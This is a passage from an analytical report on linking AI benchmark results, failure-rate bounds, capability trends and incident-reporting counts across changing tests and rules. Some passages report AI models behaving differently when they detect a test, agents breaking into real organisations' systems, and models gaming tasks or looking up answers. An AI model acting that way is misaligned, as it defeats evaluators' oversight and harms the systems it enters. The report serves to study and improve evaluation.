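The US office has made five model assessments since September 2025. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The table compares each later report with the one before it.

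| Report | Capability tests listed | Tests also in the previous report | Models also in the previous report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 8 | 8 | Six, including GPT-5 and Opus 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 9 | 4 | None |
| GLM-5.2, 8 July 2026 | 9 | 8 | GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Kimi K3, 23 July 2026 | 2 | 1 | GLM-5.2 at least |

The two 2025 reports compare well on capability because they use the same tests and mostly the same models. Their political censorship scores are not comparable, as the December report warns, because the office had expanded the set of questions.

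The link between December and May is much weaker, because the office replaced both hacking tests and the two tables have no models in common. On all four tests the office kept, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher in May than GPT-5 did in December, even though the May report concludes that the two models perform similarly.

| Test | GPT-5, December 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63% | 74% |
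| GPQA (science) | 87% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |

The most likely explanation is that V4 Pro did worse than GPT-5 on the new tests, some of which developers couldn't easily train for. That would support the office's conclusion. But the office may also have changed the prompts or token budgets on the old tests, which would make the table misleading. The May table has no GPT-5 scores for the new tests, so it can't show which explanation is right.

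The office can compare results across old and new tests better than its readers can, because it has the scores that link them. It fitted its overall scale to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and the July version also included six older benchmarks that the office no longer features, among them both 2025 hacking tests. If the office published the full table of scores by model and test, outsiders could check the links themselves. The table would contain no test questions, so the security risk looks small, at least for models already on sale.

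May and July are easier to compare because eight of the nine tests recur, and the coding and hacking tests that had token budgets in May keep the same ones. All 16 scores for the two models that appear in both months also match after rounding. The office probably carried the old results forward, since fresh runs would almost certainly have produced some random variation. The matching scores therefore don't show that the test conditions stayed the same.

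The mathematics scores apparently weren't all produced under the same conditions. In July, the office ran these tests with a special prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt comes from the page for GLM-5.2, a model released after the May report, so the older models' scores presumably come from runs without it. GLM-5.2 finished within two points of GPT-5.5 on all three tests, but it might have been clearly behind with the standard prompt.

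The July scale also left out ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 had scored 79%. The May report had estimated the Chinese lag at about eight months, and the July report matched GLM-5.2 with an American model six months older. Some of the apparent narrowing could come from dropping a test on which at least one Chinese model had done badly.

The Kimi K3 assessment has the weakest link to the hacking scale, because UK AISI and CAISI placed the model on it using ExploitBench alone. They say the model's interval is wider for that reason. Their assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on that benchmark, while the report from two weeks earlier gives 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. The later assessment doesn't explain the difference. The difference is small compared with the gap to the best American models, but comparing Kimi K3's 32% with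 the earlier report's 21.4% for GLM-5.2 would overstate the progress between the two Chinese models by about a third.

### Where linking fails

Linking scores from the old and new tests works best when the new test is a fresh sample of the same kind of task. NIST's AI 800-3, a guide to benchmark statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Only the second has a good chance of carrying over to a replacement test.

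If the new test measures a different skill, a single shift can't connect scores on the two tests. A model that is excellent at hacking puzzles may still struggle to navigate a large network, while another with similar puzzle scores does it well. The anchors then give widely different shifts. Anchor C in the worked example might have a shift of 1.9 by chance, or because it has a skill that helps only on the old test, and three anchors are too few to tell which.

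Even a single benchmark can measure more than one skill. WildJailbreak, for example, contains harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. Ai2, an AI research institute, finds that the harmful requests relate more closely to safety and the harmless ones to general reasoning. If an office linked two safeguard tests through their total scores, it could report an improvement in safety when models had only become better at recognising harmless questions.

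A change in elicitation causes a different failure. If the new test also allows ten times as many tokens, the shift reflects both the difficulty of the tasks and the larger token budget. Models that make good use of long runs gain more than others, so again no single shift is right for all of them. The office can separate the two effects by running the new test first with the old budget and then with the larger one.

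A change of scoring rule can distort a comparison even more. Krsteski and colleagues show that a rule requiring a model to pass every check can give near-zero success even when the model passes many of them. One legal benchmark in their collection has 1,000 tasks with about 60 checks each. If a model passed each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all 60 on about 5% of tasks. Switching from average to all-or-nothing scoring could then lower the same model's score from 95% to about 5%. Testers who have kept the result of each check can rescore the tests under either rule.

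Sometimes no usable anchor remains. A model that fails every task or solves every task has no finite ability on the Rasch scale. Completions alone therefore can't link Britain's Zero Energy range to the older one through GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed, or the two Astra models, which succeeded in every finished run. Claude Mythos Preview will probably help only if the UK institute also gives credit for partial progress through Zero Energy.

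Published research is unlikely to fill the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor find that only 18.4% of the full papers they examined state when the evaluation was done. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% say whether reasoning was turned on. A score without these details could come from quite different test conditions, so it is a poor baseline for comparing old and new tests.

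### When to start a new series

Sometimes a new test covers material so different from the old one that the results can't be compared fairly, and the old series should end. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) ended its series for twelfth-grade mathematics in 2005 and for science in 2009 for this reason. It also adopted a new framework for reading in 2009, but continued that trend on the basis of special studies of the old and new tests.

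A clean break between the old and new scores makes sense when so many tasks have leaked that no trustworthy anchors remain, or when the office wants to measure a danger that the old test barely covered. It is also better than a link whose interval is too wide to act on. A graph with a visible gap will mislead fewer people than a continuous line based on a bad link.

An office can extend its new series back to earlier years' models by running the new test on every older model it can still access. The cost is modest for automated tests. Krsteski and colleagues spent about $10,000 running five models on six benchmarks. Uplift studies are harder to extend backwards because the office would have to recruit new participants for each old model.

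An office, or the politicians it answers to, may also want to break the old series because it has become embarrassing, or to link it to the new one because the link gives a convenient answer. In the worked example, the new model's estimated ability is 2.77, but it would fall to 2.6 without anchor C and rise to 2.9 without anchor B. The US office committed to its benchmarks for the May report before seeing the results. It could likewise name the anchors for a link, and the largest interval it would accept, before running the new test.

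## How much old results say about new models

Even when an office can link two tests perfectly, its old results still describe old models. After a year's gap, it may have many results for models that few people still use, and it has to decide how much new testing those results can replace. Most of the failure tests will have found no failure, and the capability tests will have recorded levels that newer models have probably passed.

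### Trials without a failure

Suppose a model has never tried to copy itself out of its test environment in *n* independent trials. Its failure rate could still be about 3/*n*. A Bayesian version of this bound gives nearly the same answer and makes it possible to add older evidence. It starts from a prior, which describes what the office believed about the failure rate *p* before testing. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each clean trial multiplies the weight on a rate *p* by (1 − *p*), so high rates quickly become implausible. After *n* clean trials, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below

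1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1))

This bound is 1.0% after 300 clean trials and 4.8% after 60. If an office ran 300 clean trials on one model, closed, and reopened with money for only 60 on the model's successor, its bound would be almost five times as high even if all 60 were clean. It would need another 238 clean trials to get back to 1%, unless it could count some of the old ones.

### Counting an old trial as part of a new one

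Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced a method for this in 2000, called the power prior, which statisticians use to bring earlier data into clinical trials. It counts each of the 300 old trials as a fraction *a* of a new one, so together they contribute a factor of (1 − *p*)^(300*a*) instead of (1 − *p*)^300, and the bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/(300*a* + 61)).

| Value of *a* | New trials that the 300 old ones are worth | 95% upper bound after 60 new clean trials |
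| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (discard the old trials) | 0 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 60 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 1.4% |
| 1 (count them in full) | 300 | 0.8% |

Two officials with the same files could therefore report bounds that differ almost sixfold. The method also assumes that both sets of trials measure the same outcome. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) points out that the method doesn't correct for a change of scale, so an office that has changed its scoring has to link the tests first.

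The choice of *a* matters even more if the new model fails a trial. With one failure in the 60 new trials, the bound is 7.5% if the office discards the old trials but only 1.3% if it counts them in full (*a* = 1). An office that counts them in full would therefore report a lower risk after one failure than one that discards them would report after none. For this reason, an office should choose *a* before it runs the new trials.

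Estimating *a* from the data works badly, although it sounds more objective. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that a common way of doing this discounts the old data even when the two records agree. In the example above, an office that starts by treating all values of *a* as equally likely ends up with an average of 0.58, even though neither record contains a failure. More clean trials could never raise that average above 0.67. *ANPP* (2024) describes a result showing that, if the records differ at all, the estimate approaches zero as the samples grow. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) finds that recent theory has only partly solved the problem.

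### What could justify a value of *a*

An AI model's successor is a different product, possibly with different training data and safeguards, so the old model's test results may not apply to it. Engineers who assess software for aircraft and nuclear plants have had a similar problem for decades.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded that testing can't show that software fails less than about once in a billion hours. If assessors know little else about a system that has run for some period without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of getting through the same period again. The formula for clean trials gives the same result, since the chance of 300 more clean trials after the first 300 is about 50%. Littlewood and Strigini found that adding other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering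 practice, helps, but not enough to establish such a low failure rate.

They returned to the subject in 2020 with Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao, in a paper on replacing software with a version thought to be better. They found that relying on the old version's record can make an assessor too optimistic about the new version, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is more reliable.

Using an old model's prior can make an assessor underestimate a new model's failure rate, even when the new model is safer. Suppose the old model is equally likely to never fail or to fail in 10% of runs, while the new model is equally likely to never fail or to fail in 1%. After 60 runs of the new model without a failure, its expected failure rate is 0.35%, but an assessor who used the old model's prior would put it at 0.02%. The estimates differ because 60 clean runs almost rule out a 10% failure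 rate but are weak evidence against a 1% rate.

A better basis for *a* is how much failure rates usually change from one model to the next. *ANPP* describes work by Chen and Ibrahim that connects the two. In the simplest case, the relation is roughly

*a* = 1/(1 + *n*₀*d*²/*v*)

where *n*₀ is the number of old trials, *d* is the typical change in the failure rate between models, and *v* is *p*(1 − *p*). With a failure rate near 2% and typical changes of one percentage point, *a* is 0.4 for 300 old trials, which then count as about 118 new ones. For 3,000 old trials, *a* falls to 0.06 and they count as 184. The old record can never be worth more than *v*/*d*², or 196 trials in this case, because further testing of the old model gives no information about how the new one differs.

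Actual changes can be much larger. The refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests rose by 32.5 percentage points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. If changes of that size are normal, the entire record of an old model's refusals provides about as much evidence about the new model as two trials of the new model would. One pair of models is far too little data to estimate *d*, but an office with results for many successive models could estimate it properly, which is a reason to keep old results even when *a* is tiny.

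The office also needs a separate value for each kind of failure. If a developer puts a new model behind exactly the same input filter, a high *a* may be appropriate for old tests of the filter, but a low one is appropriate for old tests of the model's own behaviour.

### How fast capability results age

Old capability results predictably understate what new models can do. If a measured capability of the best models doubles every *D* months, then after *G* months without testing, the last result is too low by a factor of 2^(*G*/*D*). For example, with a doubling time of four months, a six-month gap makes the result too low by a factor of about 2.8.

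The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs an AI agent several times on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate:

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the predicted success rate is one half. This horizon describes how difficult the tasks are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

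In January 2026 METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. They produce very different corrections.

| Measure | Doubling time | Correction after 6 months | Correction after 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | × 1.9 | × 3.6 |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | × 2.6 | × 6.9 |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | × 4.1 | × 17 |
| UK institute, hacking tasks | 4.7 months | × 2.4 | × 5.9 |
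| Tasks done without written reasoning | 373 days | × 1.4 | × 2.0 |

The last row comes from *Think Fast* (2026), which measured models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days, but it suggests that results for one skill can go out of date much more slowly than results for another.

Evaluators can also use the formula to decide when to test again. If the last result is *H* and the danger threshold is *T*, the best models should reach the threshold after *D* × log₂(*T*/*H*), where *D* is the doubling time. If the last result is 12 hours and the threshold is 40 hours, that is about seven and a half months at a doubling time of 131 days, or five months at 89 days.

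### How far to trust the correction

Those dates depend heavily on the last measurement. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. But Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. At the upper end, the model would already have been over a 40-hour threshold when tested.

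Moving the estimate forward by six months at the 131-day rate gives about 32 hours, with a range of roughly 14 to 180 if the errors are independent. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty in the original measurement rather than in the growth rate since 2023. An office that expects to be closed for six months would therefore gain more from including a few more long tasks in its last test than from estimating the trend better.

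Time horizons are sensitive to choices that look minor. In March, METR (2026) found that using only its private tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, and that fitting other reasonable curves could lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Growth rates are less sensitive. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out in comparisons between models, but not in comparisons between a model and a threshold.

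Changing the test tasks can alter the estimated growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimated task length fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

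In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling of the time horizon is an equal advance. They refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

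This matters less for an office restarting now than it would have in 2024, because the best models left the flat region long ago. But nobody knows whether there is another flat region among tasks that take people several weeks. If there is, a model's horizon could quadruple while its real ability hardly changes.

In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

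The growth rate can also change during the gap. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If time horizons sped up in the same proportion, the 131-day doubling time would become 69 days and the six-month correction would rise from 2.6 to 6.3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the case for this acceleration. The assessment also covered models that Anthropic hadn't released, so an office that tests only public models is further behind than the elapsed time alone would indicate.

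Progress also comes in jumps. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long, while the increase expected from the 131-day trend was about 50%. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March Cotra thought this was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

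Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good objection to forecasts about jobs or research, but it is weaker for hacking, because an attacker can usually check at once whether an attack worked, much as a benchmark does.

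### When clean trials mislead

The bounds on failure rates assume independent trials, but testers usually run a model several times on each task. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same AI on the same METR task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Suppose an office's 300 clean trials were six runs on each of 50 tasks. If runs on the same task always agreed, the office would have only 50 independent trials, and the bound would be 5.7% instead of 1.0%. The correct bound is probably between the two, so the record needs to include the number of different tasks as well as the number of runs.

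*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives bounds that account for the assessor's doubts about whether tests are independent. An AI testing office could do the same, though the resulting figure would be less impressive.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and that it misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion. If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, the bound on its failure rate in ordinary use after 360 clean trials is about 8%, ten times the 0.8% in the table above. If it recognises every test, clean trials provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

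This could even reverse the usual preference for recent evidence. If newer models are better at spotting tests, a clean trial from 2024 may be stronger evidence about the model it tested than a clean trial from 2026 is about that model's successor. The power prior can't represent this, because it never gives an old trial more weight than a new one.

For very rare harms, the choice of *a* hardly matters, because an office's 300 old trials provide so little evidence about them. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 0.3% chance of appearing in 300 trials, but would occur about 100 times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials.

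### Which findings last

Findings about what models can't do go out of date fastest. The UK institute expected that no public model would complete Zero Energy in 2026, but one had by November. A finding that a model *can* do something stays useful much longer, because the developer's next flagship can usually do it too, though smaller or more specialised models may not be able to.

Ceilings probably rise fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. But limits on judgement also rise. METR staff's ratings of evaluations designed by AI models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in about a year, Newsroom America reports. A ceiling measured in one field is a poor guide to another. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times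 shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

Knowledge of how tests go wrong stays useful longer than the results themselves. When METR revised its test suite, it changed or removed 68 tasks, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily score well without doing the work. Those faults would have distorted the results of any capable model. METR still uses both software and people to check every new set of runs for cheating.

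Old results also show which kinds of failure to look for, even after the measured rates are out of date. Transcripts from 2025 in which models looked up the answers online are a poor guide to how often a 2027 model will do it, but a new team that has read them will know to check. After a gap, an office that can run only 60 trials should use most of them to test for dangerous abilities that its predecessor had ruled out and failures that its predecessor had seen. It could also put an expiry date on every claim in its reports that a model cannot do something, based on the fastest plausible doubling time.

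## Incident reports when definitions and recipients change

A new testing team will also want to know what has already gone wrong outside planned tests, and incident reports are its main source for that. But because these reports have no denominator, their number can double or halve while the models stay exactly as dangerous as before. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, distinguish three factors behind that number:

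reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported

If use of an AI system doubles and the share of incidents that get reported rises from 20% to 30%, the number of reported incidents triples even though each use is no riskier. That share depends largely on reporting rules, which a government can change abruptly.

### How an event becomes a number

An incident can be reported only if somebody notices it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. It had counted none before the review. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, described the review at a California hearing in August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Automatic monitoring also misses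 many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

The event then has to fit a definition of an incident. The EU AI Act counts only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, also includes near misses.

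A definition must also specify what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched that database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries cover many conversations, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. The number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

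Different deadlines can put reports of the same incident in different years. Developers will have 72 hours to report in New York, compared with 15 days in California. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December 2027 and reports at each deadline, New York will get the report in 2027 and California in 2028. Quick reports also contain more guesses. California lets a developer correct its first report but doesn't require it to, so a mistaken account could stay on file.

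The recipient matters because each office counts only the reports it receives. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on the largest models go to the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is assigned to combine or publish them. The EU's 2026 amendments carried the Act's incident deadlines and fines into a new paragraph of Article 75, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). That article covers the AI Office's supervision of applications that developers build on their own models. If reports on those applications now go to the AI Office, its count will rise and the national counts will fall even if the number of incidents stays the same.

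Incident categories go out of date as the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that sorts incidents by type of technology and predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That scheme would now put most incidents under "other". Revising it would fix this, but new figures would no longer be comparable with those from earlier years.

Even the last step, publication, involves discretion. California's yearly summary will cover the incidents that the state's Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, the office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public. The published count could therefore fall in a year when the office has fewer people to read public reports.

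### What the EU, California and New York require

| | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk | Frontier models | Frontier models, from January 2027 |
| Definition | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties | The Act's definition, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | California's |
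| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The same, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authorities | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
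| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | The same | Exempt from public-records requests | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Public summary | None required | None required | Yearly and anonymised | Annual reports by the new office |

BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the 2-day and 5-day limits for code signatories. Signatories must also keep their incident reports for at least five years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists New York's 72-hour limit among the main differences from California's law. Government Technology reports that the new office will publish annually.

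Under California's SB 53, harm is catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both thresholds. Anthropic's three break-ins probably wouldn't count either. Nobody was hurt, and Guru testified that the models believed they were still in an exercise, so the clause on deceiving the developer doesn't seem to apply. Some of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 may therefore be missing from California's official count, even though both companies are based there.

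The EU's wording covers more but is harder to apply. To decide whether it must report a breach of fundamental-rights duties, a developer has to work out which duties exist and what would breach them. Two careful companies could reach different answers about the same event. The European Commission has tried to make reporting less risky by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether that will hold in practice. If companies also doubt this, they may report less.

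SB 53 also allows the recipient of reports to change. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an equivalent if its reporting standards are at least about as strict. A developer can then follow the federal rules instead, even if they don't require it to send anything to California. This spares companies from filing twice. But if only one large developer switched, the state's count of reports would fall, and the anonymised summary might not reveal why. The state could avoid this by designating federal rules only if the federal government agrees to pass on copies of the reports.

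No official summary of reports under these laws seems to have come out by early December 2026. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* shows no filing yet. The reports will not be public. Legislators may see them, possibly with passages redacted as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The first summary will be much more useful in 2030 if it gives the number of reports received as well as the number reviewed, separates developers' reports from the public's, and states the definition in force.

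### The 2025 change in self-driving crash reports

Self-driving cars are a well-documented example of an AI technology whose reporting rules changed. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes in which automated driving was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) narrowed this requirement, effective 16 June 2025.

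Companies with fully automated vehicles used to have to report any crash that damaged property. Now they generally have to report a crash without injuries or other serious features only if the damage exceeds $1,000. They must still report some crashes below that figure, such as those in which the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle. For partial systems such as Tesla's, which need an attentive driver, companies no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing.

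The robotaxi company Waymo (2025) explained in its release notes that it had stopped comparing its overall rate of crashes involving any damage or injury with that of human drivers, because human drivers' crash records have no such lopsided threshold. It expected airbag deployments and injuries to stay comparable, because those crashes remain reportable under the new rules. Waymo has an obvious interest in its safety record, but anyone can check this reasoning against the order. NHTSA took the precaution of putting reports from before and after 16 June in separate files, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

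The effect on Tesla is harder to measure. An Associated Press review, carried by Carrier Management (2025), found that Teslas accounted for more than 800 of 1,040 crashes reported for partial systems in the previous 12 months. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive and then an adviser to Trump, had complained about the old rules, and one analyst expected the new ones to reduce Tesla's reports significantly. NHTSA replied that only 8% of reported crashes had qualified through towing alone, which would be about 83 crashes in the year AP examined. But the column that records towing was mostly blank, so neither estimate is easy to check.

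Descriptions of individual crashes proved more useful than that column. In *Rise of the machines* (July 2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger reviewed the reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 using a different definition, based on whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The same reports produced four very different totals.

| What they counted | Total |
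| --- | --- |
| Records in the database | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation in use | 736 |
| Crashes a person would or might have reported to the police | about 160 |

Much of the first drop in reports came from eliminating duplicates. A carmaker and its subsidiary might both have reported the same crash, but the 2025 amendment usually requires only one of them to report it. Someone who only counts records could therefore wrongly conclude that cars had become safer.

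With the last definition, Teoh and colleagues could finally compare equivalent crashes. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They needed Waymo's mileage to calculate this, which the company volunteers but NHTSA doesn't require. They also warn that reading every description by hand can't continue as fleets grow. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep those descriptions confidential, which could make it impossible for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

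Analysts can show how far a finding depends on the definition even without a full set of recoded reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares automated vehicles' crashes with human drivers' under several definitions. Automated vehicles had a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes under every definition. They seemed to have a larger share of backing crashes only when the study counted crashes that ended in a tow, and companies may tow an automated vehicle for reasons unrelated to damage.

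NHTSA's reporting requirement is also temporary. It lasts three years from the agency's April 2025 amendment, so it will lapse in April 2028 unless renewed.

### Missing police forces and a redefined category

The FBI's change of crime-reporting system in 2021 shows that lost coverage can matter more than a new definition. The old system counted only the most serious offence in each incident, while the new one can record up to ten. Before the change, the FBI converted detailed records into the old format and found that the new rules raised the counts for the main types of crime by about 3% at most.

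But many police forces weren't ready when the FBI stopped accepting the old format. The agencies that supplied data for 2021 covered only about 65% of the population, compared with well over 90% in a normal year. The New York City and Los Angeles police departments were among those missing. The national estimates were too uncertain to show whether murder had risen or fallen. The FBI accepted the old format again for 2022, and coverage recovered to more than 90%.

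An AI office that introduces a new form could avoid losing reports by accepting the old form until every major developer has switched. There are only about five frontier developers, so if one fell behind, the office could lose a fifth of its reporters and perhaps far more than a fifth of the incidents.

The US inventory of federal AI uses has kept its coverage better but changed one of its categories. Agencies must list their uses of AI every year. An order from Trump's first term created this requirement, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The total rose from roughly 700 in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024. According to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, some year-to-year changes reflect better reporting, since agencies had been unsure what to include.

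About 16% of the entries in the 2024 inventory, or roughly 340, were in the Biden administration's category for uses that affect people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced that category with one for "high-impact" uses. Its list of examples still includes medical devices and biometric identification, but no longer includes election integrity or copying someone's voice without consent. If the high-risk share falls below 16%, readers won't know whether agencies gave up risky uses or no longer had to label them. The government published its instructions to agencies in earlier years but not for the 2025 inventory, and FedScoop obtained those independently.

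### Recovering a trend after the threshold changes

Suppose an office requires reports of AI incidents that cause at least $10,000 in damage and receives 200 in the first year. It then raises the threshold to $50,000 and receives 120 in the second. The higher threshold could explain the entire 40% fall in the published count, so a minister might be wrong to cite the fall as evidence that AI has become safer.

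The remedy is double coding, which means classifying the same incidents under both definitions. The office goes back to the first year's 200 files and finds that 100 involved damage of at least $50,000.

| | $10,000 threshold | $50,000 threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 200 | 100, from recoding the same files |
| Year 2 | Not collected | 120 |

The new threshold halves the count. Counted by the same definition, incidents rose by 20%, from 100 to 120. If incidents happen independently, chance alone could explain that rise, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 8% to a rise of 56%. The apparent 40% fall therefore came from the new threshold, and the true number probably rose or stayed about the same. The office would still need figures on AI use to tell whether AI had become riskier.

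Recoding works in this direction because every incident above $50,000 is also above $10,000. The office can't continue the old series from the second year's reports, because nobody reported incidents between $10,000 and $50,000 that year. If it had lowered the threshold instead, it could have continued the old series by picking out the larger incidents from the new reports.

The old files must give the amount of damage. If they recorded only that an incident was "reportable", the office would have the same problem as analysts working with NHTSA's blank towing column. Where a definition calls for judgement, at least two people should code each file separately. Teoh and colleagues settled a case when two of the three authors agreed, and discussed the rest.

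For years whose files are lost, the office can halve the old count. This assumes that large incidents always made up half the total. If an earlier year had 160 reports, the estimate is 80, but if only 40% were large, the correct count is 64.

When neither definition contains the other, the office needs to plan a period when both are used, much like a bridge study between two tests. For the federal AI inventory, agencies could have marked each use under both the Biden and Trump definitions for one year, which would have added one column to a spreadsheet.

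### Shared formats and voluntary databases

Shared formats make it easier to combine reports from different offices and to recode them later. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. Its definition of an incident covers harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities and the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that the framework was meant as a benchmark for every country, but no government has to use it.

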